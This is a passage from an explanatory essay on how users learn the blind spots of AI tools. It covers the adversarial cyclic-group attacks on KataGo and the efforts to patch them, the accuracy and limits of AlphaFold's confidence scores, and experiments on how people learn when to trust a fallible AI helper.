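Wu has also suggested a cause, which is still a hypothesis. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points, and information about one end of a large group mostly reaches the other end step by step. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) summarise Wu's idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, writing that the network learns a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups.

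The network might, for example, add up a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to stone. That works if the group's branches never rejoin. In a loop, the count could travel around and include the same liberties twice, so a group about to die would look safe. Self-play would do little to correct this, because it rarely produces such loops.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop itself triggers the error. In a position from one of Pelrine's games, they changed the colour of a single stone to break the loop. This moved the score by at most a point and didn't affect the best move or the fate of any group, but it dramatically altered the evaluation in many versions of KataGo. The two positions produced similar activity in the network up to layer 25 of about 40, but a few sets of numbers differed sharply in layer 26. The same sets had changed in a version that Wu had trained on loops.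 The network evidently treats loops differently, but these measurements don't show whether double-counting liberties is the reason.

Tseng and colleagues tested the part of the hypothesis that attributes the weakness to convolution. They trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a network in which any part of the board can influence any other within one layer. The program beat professionals in two of three games, though it was weaker than KataGo. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training. After training against this program, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

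The transformer misjudged a loop even on an 11 by 11 board, where information doesn't have far to travel. At 512 visits it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, although Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

Tseng and colleagues allow that a transformer with many more than 16 layers might defend cyclic groups successfully. But convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness, and they think self-play is the most likely remaining one. Their transformer and a convolutional network they trained for comparison both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as self-play made them stronger. They did not test this explanation directly, which would require an equally strong program that had learned in some other way.

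### Three attempts at a repair

In mid-December 2022, Wu began to train KataGo on cyclic groups. He picked positions from the attacker's games and spent hours adding pairs of positions in which the same group had more liberties in one than in the other. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions. When Go players online found other arrangements, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

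The repair worked against the attacker it was based on, which by May 2023 won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

Tseng and colleagues continued these attacks against later networks. They report in their summary that retraining raised the attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used to train the defended network. They don't give KataGo's visit count alongside that figure, though it strongly affects the win rate. Their more detailed results and those of Wang and colleagues show the attackers' win rates at two levels of search.

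| Network under attack | Attacker wins, network at 4,096 visits | Attacker wins, network at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before training on loops | 97% | not given |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not given |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% |

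In each row the attacker had trained against that network or an earlier version of it. The figures for KataGo don't show steady decline or recovery, because the attackers differ in training and luck. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network built a longer and larger loop than the original attacker did. By then Wu had added positions from two newer attacks to KataGo's training, but a further variant won more than half its games even at 65,536 visits.

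The network in the fifth row comes from a more thorough defence. Tseng and colleagues trained a KataGo network against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the network's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The network learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each attacker it had trained against. The final attacker, which the network had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training this attacker took 26% as much compute as training the network.

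The nine rounds of training gave the network some protection. Two other new attackers, trained without access to the intermediate networks, won 81% and 91% of games when the network used 512 visits but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The network also remained far stronger than any person in normal play. However, each variant of the attack has to be discovered before the network can be trained against it, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

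One attacker found a weakness that doesn't involve cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues call its method the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The attacker captures them, and KataGo then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that move, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly above about 1,000 visits.

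Pelrine tried to copy the newer attacks by hand. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used a single visit, and it failed at 256 and 512. One of the attacks on loops took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, since he had to chain several traps together. The large-loop attack succeeded on his third attempt, against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The transformer, playing at 65,536 visits, was the easiest to beat. So the patches made some attacks harder for a person to carry out, but he could still exploit the weakness.

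### What a player can do with the description

The nine rounds of training produced loops that varied in size, position and the number of enemy stones inside. Each variation could be a new problem for the networks, but Tseng and colleagues point out that the differences hardly matter to people, and someone who knows how to beat one version almost certainly knows how to beat them all. The description "a large group that closes into a loop and isn't yet safe" covers cases that the program's own training does not. It also fit the weakness in every KataGo network from 2022 to 2024 that the researchers attacked, while a list of known shapes went out of date with each patch.

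A person is clearly right to override the program when it is defending a cyclic group. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could defend correctly against these attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. In almost all other judgements in Go, the program is right more often than the amateur.

A player who studies a game with KataGo can therefore ignore its evaluation of a loop until they have counted the liberties by hand. The same caution makes sense for a loop with one stone missing, because KataGo seems to misjudge those too. The player can also repeat the researchers' experiment as a check, changing one stone to break the loop without affecting anything else important and then comparing the two evaluations. If they differ widely, at least one of them is wrong. Loops that put a whole game at risk are rare, so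 the extra work is small.

Giving KataGo more search is a weaker check. Wang and colleagues collected ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win against an early version of the attacker. KataGo found a winning move in none of them at 1,600 visits, in two at 5,000 and in eight at 500,000. A player who raises the visits learns something if the evaluation changes, but an unchanged evaluation proves little, because KataGo got some positions wrong even after a billion visits.

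The description doesn't cover the gift attack, which someone watching for loops would not notice. Even a loop can be easy to miss when the final attack looks like normal play. One attacker got KataGo to build its loop out of shapes that players regard as secure connections, then threatened to cut one of them. KataGo made the natural move to keep its stones connected, which used up its own liberties, and lost the whole group.

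### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo in 2026

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how often a newly trained attacker would beat the networks of 2026. New variants of the attack have followed earlier patches, so there is little reason to assume the weakness is gone.

The best-known recent defeat of KataGo was of a different kind, a handicap match in Seoul in July 2026 that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls this the first official series win by a person over KataGo under the match's handicap terms. Shin played Black and started each game with two stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points.

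The time limits also favoured him. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. KataGo reportedly searched 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

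Shin had planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son reports that KataGo's second move in the first game was so unusual that it ruined a month of preparation. Shin thought the move might have set KataGo back about a point. He lost his lead in a fight on the lower side and resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game, Shin steered into a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves that he knew by heart. It settled about a quarter of the board in a few minutes and left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. 羊城晚报 identifies it as the Flying Dagger, which had troubled early KataGo networks. Shin only needed to finish the sequence with most of his lead intact, even if KataGo played it correctly. He later cut a large white group in two with his 102nd move and won by 4.5 points. In the third game, he concentrated on territory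 and won by 11.5 points.

None of these accounts mentions a cyclic group or any other known bug. The Korea Times quotes Shin on the program's weakness: "it is too perfect. Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." His remark describes KataGo's style and doesn't identify positions where its moves or evaluations are wrong. Three games also don't establish that a two-stone head start is enough. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with the same head start. After the match, he said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms.

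Pelrine had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won, while Shin, the best player in the world, received two and lost one game in three. The bots, networks and conditions were different, so the two results don't measure the gap exactly. But Pelrine is a much weaker player than Shin, and his main advantage was a description of where the program fails, which Shin did not use.

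## AlphaFold: what its confidence scores reveal and what they miss

KataGo gives no early warning when it misjudges a loop, but each structure AlphaFold predicts comes with pLDDT and PAE scores, which estimate how large the errors are likely to be and where they lie. Structural biologists have checked these scores against laboratory results and found that errors grow as confidence falls. They have also found cases where high confidence means little, such as proteins that fold only with a partner.

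### Two scores for two kinds of error

pLDDT is a prediction of how a structure would do on a test called LDDT, the local distance difference test. The test compares a predicted structure with a reference, usually an experimental one. For each residue, it takes the distances to surrounding atoms in the reference, normally those within 15 ångströms. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.5 Å across.) It then works out what percentage of these distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four percentages. A residue with 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% scores 82.5.

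LDDT can't be calculated for a protein whose structure is unknown. Sarti and Cazals (2026) explain in *Fold or flop* that DeepMind therefore trained a separate part of the network to predict each residue's LDDT score, using proteins with known structures. By convention, this predicted score, called pLDDT, is very high at 90 or more, high from 70 to 90, low from 50 to 70 and very low below 50. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, a free collection of more than 200 million predictions, colours each residue by its band.

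PAE covers errors over longer distances, and AlphaFold gives one value for every ordered pair of residues. The value for residues A and B is the error AlphaFold expects in B's position, in ångströms, when the predicted and true structures are aligned at A. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact units that fold separately, joined by flexible links. If PAE is 2 Å within each domain and 25 Å between them, the shape of each domain is probably right, but its placement relative to the others is close to a guess. pLDDT can still be above 90 throughout every domain because it only covers errors over short distances.

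Both scores estimate how well a single predicted structure would match an experimental one. They don't indicate whether the protein has a second shape, whether it holds the predicted shape without a partner, or how tightly two proteins bind. Sarti and Cazals cite evidence that pLDDT does not track flexibility within compact, folded proteins, so a biologist can't take a drop in pLDDT there as a sign of movement.

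### How closely pLDDT tracks error

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with X-ray crystallography data. In this method, researchers use the way a protein crystal scatters X-rays to calculate a density map, which shows where the electrons are. They then build an atomic model into the map and deposit it in the Protein Data Bank. Terwilliger and colleagues calculated maps for 102 proteins without using the deposited models, so mistakes in those models could not bias the maps. The deposited models fitted these maps much better than the predictions did, with a mean correlation of 0.86 against 0.56.

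A protein's shape varies slightly between crystal forms because neighbouring molecules press on it differently. To allow for this, the researchers also compared pairs of high-resolution structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, measuring the distances between the central carbon atoms of matching residues.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Errors above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
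| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | does not apply | 0.3 Å | 5% |

pLDDT ranks residues usefully, since each lower band has larger errors. But even above 90, the typical error was twice the difference between two crystal forms, and one residue in ten was more than 2 Å out of place. Multiplying the shares in the table suggests that about 13% of all residues were that far out. About two thirds of them had a pLDDT above 90, simply because most residues did, and only about an eighth had a pLDDT below 70. A biologist who doubted only the residues below 70 would have missed most of the large errors in these proteins.

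The share of residues in each confidence band would differ for other sets of proteins. In AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90 and 42% score below 70. The figures for the two lowest bands in the table are also based on few residues.

pLDDT isn't meant to measure some of these errors. Predicted distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart were typically off by only 0.1 Å, but those between atoms about 50 Å apart were off by 0.7 Å. The predictions were often accurate locally but slightly distorted overall. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly warped each prediction to match the deposited model, the median difference fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, the same as between pairs of crystal structures after warping.

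Warping can't repair every error. In one protein, the predicted path of six neighbouring residues ran outside the density map, although pLDDT was above 90 for all the residues the researchers displayed. Side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another, were less reliable than the backbone that carries them. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% had a side chain in a different position from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%.

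Whether such errors matter depends on how the prediction is used. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it can spoil an attempt to fit a drug molecule into a pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues looked up the 733 residues that the original publications discussed by name. AlphaFold got 7% of their side chains clearly wrong, the same share as for all residues, so it was no more accurate at the places that interested the biologists most.

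### Different kinds of low confidence

A pLDDT below 70 can mean several things. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, surveyed such regions in AlphaFold 2's predictions for human proteins. They sorted the residues by packing (whether a residue has the close contacts with the rest of the protein that a folded chain has) and by the number of outliers, such as bond angles that real proteins rarely show.

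| Type | Packing | Outliers | What it probably is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbed wire | Little | Many | Wide loops where AlphaFold has made no real prediction |
| Pseudostructure | Little | Few | Isolated pieces that resemble helices or strands but lack their usual bonds |
| Near-predictive | Close | Few | Protein-like structure, sometimes nearly correct |
| Unphysical (rare) | Close | Many | Mostly loops that pass too close to, or even through, another part of the chain |

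Most barbed wire has a pLDDT below 50, so removing residues below that score removes most of it. Pseudostructure occurs across the whole pLDDT range from 20 to 70. It can mislead users because the AlphaFold database viewer draws many of these pieces as ribbons, the usual symbol for well-formed helices and strands.

The near-predictive type matters because AlphaFold's confidence scores for it are too low. Williams and colleagues found their best examples in two parts of a large complex that helps cells start making proteins. AlphaFold scored one part low and the other very low, yet both predictions matched a structure from electron microscopy well. A user who deletes everything below 70 would discard both accurate predictions.

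They found few other matches and called the search "an exercise in frustration". AlphaFold predicts most proteins that behave well in the laboratory with high confidence, so few experimental structures are available to check its low-confidence regions. The evidence therefore shows that some near-predictive regions are almost right, but it is too sparse to estimate what share are. Williams and colleagues added a tool to Phenix, a widely used package for determining structures, that labels each residue by type.

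How tightly residues are packed also reveals errors in regions with pLDDT above 70. Sarti and Cazals describe two kinds of false structure that often receive high pLDDT scores: helices 100 to 300 residues long, often with sharp bends, and beta solenoids, which are chains of strands wound into a coil. A simple check of backbone geometry found 20,066 residues in implausible shapes among AlphaFold's human proteins. Sarti and Cazals then built a second score, abstraqt, which counts how many residues lie within 10 Å of each residue and its neighbours. It compares the pattern with the 100 most similar examples in a library of plausible and implausible structures. They had no reliable set of correct answers to test abstraqt on, so they looked for proteins where it disagrees with pLDDT instead of measuring its accuracy.

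### Disordered regions

Many proteins contain *intrinsically disordered* regions, which are important in signalling and in controlling genes but don't settle into a single structure. In AlphaFold 2, low confidence was a good sign of disorder. DeepMind's survey *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) tested pLDDT on a standard benchmark for disorder prediction and reported a score of 0.897, meaning that a randomly chosen disordered residue has a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time. The best specialised programs did about as well. AlphaFold 2 also drew disordered regions as loose, easily recognised ribbons.

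AlphaFold 3 builds a structure by starting from random atom positions and refining them in steps. This method sometimes produces false order, such as a neat helix in a region that has none, according to *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a guide from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the AlphaFold database. EMBL-EBI describes these hallucinations as quite rare and usually marked by a pLDDT well below 50. But the false helix looks like any other helix, so people who learned to spot disorder by its appearance now have to check the pLDDT.

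Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, report a much higher figure. They ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins, each over 75% disordered, from DisProt, a database of proteins with experimentally established disorder. They counted a residue as predicted ordered if its pLDDT was above 70 and predicted disordered if it was below. The predictions agreed with DisProt for 68% of residues and were hallucinations for 22%. For the other 10%, AlphaFold 3 predicted order in regions that are disordered on their own but can fold under some conditions.

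The 22% includes two opposite errors, predicted order in a disordered region and predicted disorder in an ordered one, so the share with false order alone is smaller. DisProt had no information on conditional folding for 45 of the proteins, and some residues counted as falsely ordered may fold when a partner is present. Some counted as falsely disordered may really be disordered, since laboratories often study one region of a protein and leave the rest unannotated.

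EMBL-EBI and the preprint also measure different things. A false helix with a pLDDT of 40 is the typical hallucination for EMBL-EBI, but Gopalan and Narayanan would count it as a correct prediction of disorder because the score is below 70. They are concerned with confident errors. These occur, and rerunning the program doesn't reveal them. Fifteen predictions per protein, made from three random starting points, gave nearly the same scores.

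### Folds that need a partner

When AlphaFold confidently predicts a structure for a disordered protein, the structure may be one the protein takes only under other conditions. *DisProt in 2024*, a report on the DisProt database, lists proteins that experiments have shown to be disordered on their own but that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. The bacterial protein YefM folds when it binds another protein, calsequestrin-1 folds when it binds calcium, and 4E-BP2 folds after an enzyme attaches phosphate groups to it. AlphaFold may have learned the folded structures from similar proteins in complexes in the Protein Data Bank, or its training may have favoured folded answers. A biologist can't tell from a high pLDDT whether the predicted structure shows the protein on its own or after binding or modification.

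Including a protein's binding partner often makes little difference to AlphaFold's confidence scores. Gopalan and Narayanan reran AlphaFold 3 on 17 proteins with conditionally folding regions, adding molecules that the proteins normally bind, and 89% of residues stayed on the same side of the pLDDT cutoff. This fits the idea that the prediction for the protein alone already showed the bound form. But in alpha-synuclein, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, only 38% of residues did so, and the prediction became more disordered.

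Leaving out a partner can also distort the prediction for an ordinary folded protein. One protein in Terwilliger and colleagues' sample forms a pair in which the two chains swap domains. AlphaFold 2 received only one chain and predicted a compact structure with the domain folded back onto that chain.

AlphaFold 2 also leaves out ligands (small molecules that bind to proteins), metal ions and chemical modifications. AlphaFold 3 accepts many of these as input. Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Lee report in *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (2026) that it placed ligands 50% more accurately than the best traditional physics-based methods on the PoseBusters benchmark. Gopalan and Narayanan still could not model ten of their proteins under the conditions that make them fold, because AlphaFold 3 could not represent certain lipids, some small molecules or environmental stress.

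### Mutations that barely change the prediction

Biologists often want to know how a mutation, a change to a protein's sequence, affects its shape. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3 responds to severe changes, using 200 proteins whose structures became public after the model's training data ended. The researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids in each protein, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage. Many put a large, water-loving amino acid where a small, water-avoiding one had been. The researchers concentrated the changes near the middle of the chain, which is more likely to lie in the protein's core. Targeting buried amino acids directly gave almost the same results.

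The researchers compared each new prediction with AlphaFold's prediction for the original sequence using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and usually indicates the same overall fold when it is above 0.5. On average, single-chain proteins kept the same predicted fold with 40% of their residues replaced, and the great majority kept it with 10% deleted. Contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half the predicted interfaces had changed substantially at 20% replacement.

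AlphaFold 3 gives each prediction an overall *ranking score*, and users commonly treat a score above 0.6 as high. The average score was 0.73 after 5% of the residues had been changed and still 0.62 after 20%. Deletions lowered it faster, from 0.76 at 1% to 0.48 at 10%. A user who relied on the score would have noticed the most severe deletions but accepted predictions for many proteins whose cores the researchers had deliberately wrecked.

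ESMFold, which predicts structures from a single sequence without aligning related ones, changed its predictions much sooner as residues were replaced. In one protein with 40% of its residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's prediction had a TM-score of 0.75 with the original, and ESMFold's had 0.29. ESMFold is less accurate on natural proteins, and the study doesn't show that its changed predictions were right.

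The study's main weakness is that nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory. Natural relatives that share 60% of their sequence nearly always have the same fold, so AlphaFold's prediction that the fold survives 40% replacement might seem reasonable. Feldman and colleagues answer that evolution removes substitutions that destroy a protein, whereas they chose substitutions that should do damage. They accept that a few proteins may tolerate the smaller changes but think it highly unlikely that this explains the results for 200 proteins. Their argument is strong when 40% of the sequence is replaced but weaker at 5%.

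The cause is uncertain too. When the researchers made the replacements, they left AlphaFold's alignment of related sequences unchanged, so it still described the original family. When they rebuilt the alignments from the mutated sequences, the predictions changed slightly less. Training data may also contribute, because the Protein Data Bank consists almost entirely of stable proteins and contains few examples of mutations that ruin a protein. For single chains, AlphaFold 3's confidence had a correlation of 0.39 with how closely the protein's structure resembled its best match in the older part of the Protein Data Bank, but only 0.03 with how similar the two sequences were. Some of its confidence may therefore reflect familiarity with a shape more than evidence that this sequence adopts it.

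Feldman and colleagues recommend comparing AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold when altering a sequence. For a few mutations, they suggest programs trained on measurements of protein stability, such as ThermoMPNN. Experiments would be most useful where AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold disagree, though the disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong.

### Proteins with more than one shape

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds. Feldman and colleagues took 15 of these and changed the residues that earlier experiments had linked to the switch. Below the 40% level, AlphaFold 3's predictions still had an average TM-score of 0.63 with its original predictions, and the ranking score stayed high. The proteins were small single chains, which AlphaFold usually handles best.

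Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), in *AlphaFold two years on*, a review from Google DeepMind, explain that AlphaFold 2's designers built it to predict one conformation per sequence. Users can get a second shape by giving the program only some of the related sequences, or by supplying a template of the other state and weakening the alignment so that the template has more influence. But a biologist can't tell from pLDDT that a second shape exists, and so needs another reason to look for one.

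The 2024 round of CASP included a test of this. *The Disordome Paradigm*, a 2026 review of disordered proteins, cites the results for ten targets with several states as evidence that the problem remains open.

### A peptide placed backwards

Even careful experimental checks can confirm a wrong AlphaFold model if they test only the part that is right. MAGE-A4, a protein normally made mainly in the testes but also made by several cancers, binds RAD18, an enzyme that helps cells copy damaged DNA. In *Structural basis for RAD18 regulation by MAGEA4*, Griffith-Jones, Álvarez and colleagues (2024) studied how a short segment of RAD18 attaches to MAGE-A4. They could not crystallise the pair, so they modelled it with AlphaFold 2, which placed the segment in a groove on MAGE-A4. The pLDDT at the interface was between 70 and 90, which they took as support for the model.

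They then tested the model in three ways. In pulldown experiments, researchers attach a tag to one protein, pull it out of a mixture and see whether the other protein comes with it. Changing any of four RAD18 residues at the predicted interface weakened binding, and two of the changes almost abolished it. Calorimetry, which measures the heat released or absorbed when molecules bind, gave a dissociation constant of 405 nanomolar for the normal proteins, where a lower value means tighter binding. Changing one MAGE-A4 residue in the groove made binding about four times weaker, and changing three eliminated it. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) experiments, the signals of MAGE-A4 residues shift when their surroundings change. Adding the RAD18 segment caused large shifts in and around the groove.

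Forker, Fleming and colleagues then crystallised MAGE-A4 with the RAD18 segment (*Crystal structure of MAGEA4 MHD-RAD18 R6BD reveals a flipped binding mode*, 2024). The segment sat in the same groove but ran in the opposite direction. They also ran AlphaFold-Multimer, a version made for complexes, and all five of its models had the segment the wrong way round. Three of these models matched the earlier one, and the other two were shifted by about 15 Å.

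The pulldown, calorimetry and NMR experiments identified residues that matter for binding. Both structures use many of the same MAGE-A4 residues and the same face of the RAD18 helix, so these results fit either one. They differ in which MAGE-A4 residue touches which RAD18 residue. An experiment that tested pairs of residues could have distinguished the two models, for instance by attaching a chemical linker to one end of the segment and seeing which part of MAGE-A4 it reaches.

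In their reply, *Response to Forker et al* (2024), Griffith-Jones, Álvarez and colleagues point out that they had identified the right groove and residues, and that their conclusions did not depend on the direction in which the helix binds. They suspect that PAE may not change much when a short helix flips on a small hydrophobic surface, and suggest that the segment may bind in both directions. Forker and colleagues acknowledge that crystal packing can affect how a short peptide binds, and that full-length RAD18 may behave differently. The model was good enough to guide mutations in the groove, but a chemist who used it to design a drug around particular pairs of residues would have started from the wrong contacts.

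### How biologists learned where to doubt AlphaFold

Structural biologists had a large advantage over chess and Go players because laboratories kept publishing protein structures determined independently of AlphaFold. Researchers can run the program on the sequences of structures that became public after its training data ended, then compare its predictions with those structures. Terwilliger and colleagues used every unique protein structure from a six-month period that depositors had solved by one particular method, a sign that the structure had been hard to solve. This avoided picking examples that made AlphaFold look good or bad.

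Because CASP is blind, entrants can't tune their methods to the answers. The contest began in 1994, and predictions rarely reached near-experimental quality before AlphaFold 2. A parallel series, CAID, assesses predictions of disorder. *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* describes how CAID's organisers turned AlphaFold's output into three simple predictors. One treats low pLDDT as disorder. Another predicts that residues will bind a partner if they have high pLDDT despite being exposed on the surface. High confidence in an exposed stretch can mislead someone who wants the shape of the protein alone, but it is also a clue that a partner is missing from the prediction.

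Routine crystallography also tests AlphaFold's predictions. Crystallographers often need an approximate structure, generally accurate to within about 1.5 Å, before they can interpret their X-ray data. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that AlphaFold's predictions served this purpose for 208 of 215 structures, which is strong evidence that large parts of them were accurate. Phenix and CCP4, the two main crystallography software packages, now convert pLDDT into an estimate of uncertainty and remove low-confidence regions. They can also use PAE to split a protein into domains, so that the user can place each one separately. Users can therefore distrust specific parts of a prediction without having to remember where AlphaFold tends to fail.

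Validation programs such as MolProbity check whether a structure's bond angles and contacts are physically plausible, without needing an experimental structure for comparison. Williams and colleagues used such checks to identify barbed wire, the physically implausible regions in some AlphaFold predictions. But a plausible structure can still be wrong. The reversed RAD18 segment looked like a reasonable helix in a suitable groove, and only a new experiment revealed the mistake.

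### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 in 2026

Biologists in 2026 use both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3. Most ready-made structures come from AlphaFold 2, because the public database consists of its predictions. AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, is the newest version in Chakraborty and colleagues' April 2026 review, and Feldman and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard in the field. ESMFold remains useful for comparison, and open programs such as Boltz-1 also predict complexes.

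AlphaFold 3 improved on several earlier weaknesses. Its predictions can include ligands, ions, DNA and RNA, and Feldman and colleagues found it significantly more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on 100 proteins unlike those in its training data, especially on complexes. Williams and colleagues see some signs that it gives higher confidence to regions that AlphaFold 2 predicted nearly correctly but scored too low. Its main new weakness is that it sometimes predicts ordered structure in disordered regions.

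From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3, the correlation between ranking score and accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.59 on single chains but fell from 0.83 to 0.72 on complexes. Users normally generate five structures and keep the one with the best score. That structure was the most accurate of the five only about 25% of the time for AlphaFold 3 and at most 35% for AlphaFold 2, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking the wrong structure usually loses little accuracy, about 0.01 on the TM-score for AlphaFold 3, because the five tend to be similar. In the worst cases, though, the loss was 0.17 for the overall fold and more than 0.4 on DockQ, a scale from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of contacts between chains.

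These comparisons cover at most a few hundred proteins. Williams and colleagues could survey AlphaFold 2's low-confidence regions across all human proteins because the predictions were already public. They expect systematic study of AlphaFold 3 to stay limited until a similar collection of its predictions exists.

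## Learning a tool's errors from feedback, and relearning them after an update

Structural biologists could check AlphaFold against structures that laboratories kept publishing. Most users have no such archive and learn from their own results, one case at a time, where a tool fails. People can do this within a few dozen cases if the errors follow a simple rule and each result comes immediately. They do much worse when the errors are erratic, and an update to the tool can invalidate what they have learned.

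### A game with a fallible helper

Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of learning in a computer game set on an assembly line. For each object, a program named Marvin recommended the label "defective" or "not defective". The player either accepted the recommendation or pressed a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. The game then showed the result. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

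The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so players could learn to predict Marvin's errors but not to judge the objects themselves. The errors depended on visible features such as an object's colour, shape and size. For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some slow learners who were trying, so the results may make the learning look easier than it was.

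In one worker's game, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting its recommendations for small blue circles and lost money on several before overriding those too. Then she accepted a wrong recommendation on another small red circle. After that loss she treated all small circles alike and made the best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

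Her early belief was too narrow, because it left out cases where Marvin failed. Bansal and colleagues call such a belief over-fitted. A player can also hold an over-general belief, such as distrusting Marvin on every small object when it fails only on small circles. A player who is too trusting loses 16 cents at a time, which is hard to miss, while one who is too suspicious forgoes 4 cents and may never find out that the suspicion was too broad.

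On average, players' earnings moved closer to those of someone who knew the error boundary from the start.

### Simple, complex and erratic boundaries

The researchers then varied the rule behind Marvin's errors. They call an error boundary *parsimonious* if its description is short, so "red squares" is more parsimonious than "red squares or small circles". Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed a more parsimonious rule. To make sure the result didn't depend on some features being easier to notice, the researchers used equivalent rules for different players, such as "blue circles" instead of "red squares".

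Players generally earned less as the number of visible features grew. More features allow more possible rules. If every feature has two possible values, there are 12 two-condition rules such as "red squares" for three features and 40 for five. But for a given number of features, players earned more when a single rule had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. "Small red squares" is a longer rule than "red squares", but it covers fewer objects, so players can safely accept Marvin's answer more often.

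The other property they studied is *stochasticity*, or how far a boundary is from cleanly separating errors from right answers. They compared four versions of the game. The last two columns follow from the payments.

| Errors inside the region | Errors outside it | Average result of accepting inside | Average result of accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
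| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of players making the best choice rose to 100% during the game, although players found Marvin harder to learn as its errors became less regular. In the fourth, the share stayed close to 50%. Scattered errors outside the region gave players misleading evidence about where the region lay. They also reduced the reward for accepting outside it from 4 cents to 1, so a player who had found the region still had little reason to trust Marvin elsewhere. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

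KataGo's handling of cyclic groups resembles the first three versions, because it often errs there and, by human standards, seldom errs elsewhere. AlphaFold's confidence scores are closer to the fourth. A biologist who treats a pLDDT of 70 as a sharp cutoff will find large errors above it and some fairly accurate residues below it.

### Learning what a confidence score means

Users who know how to read a tool's confidence score don't have to find its failure regions themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to read a misleading score. They recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. On each trial, the participant watched moving coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned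 the result.

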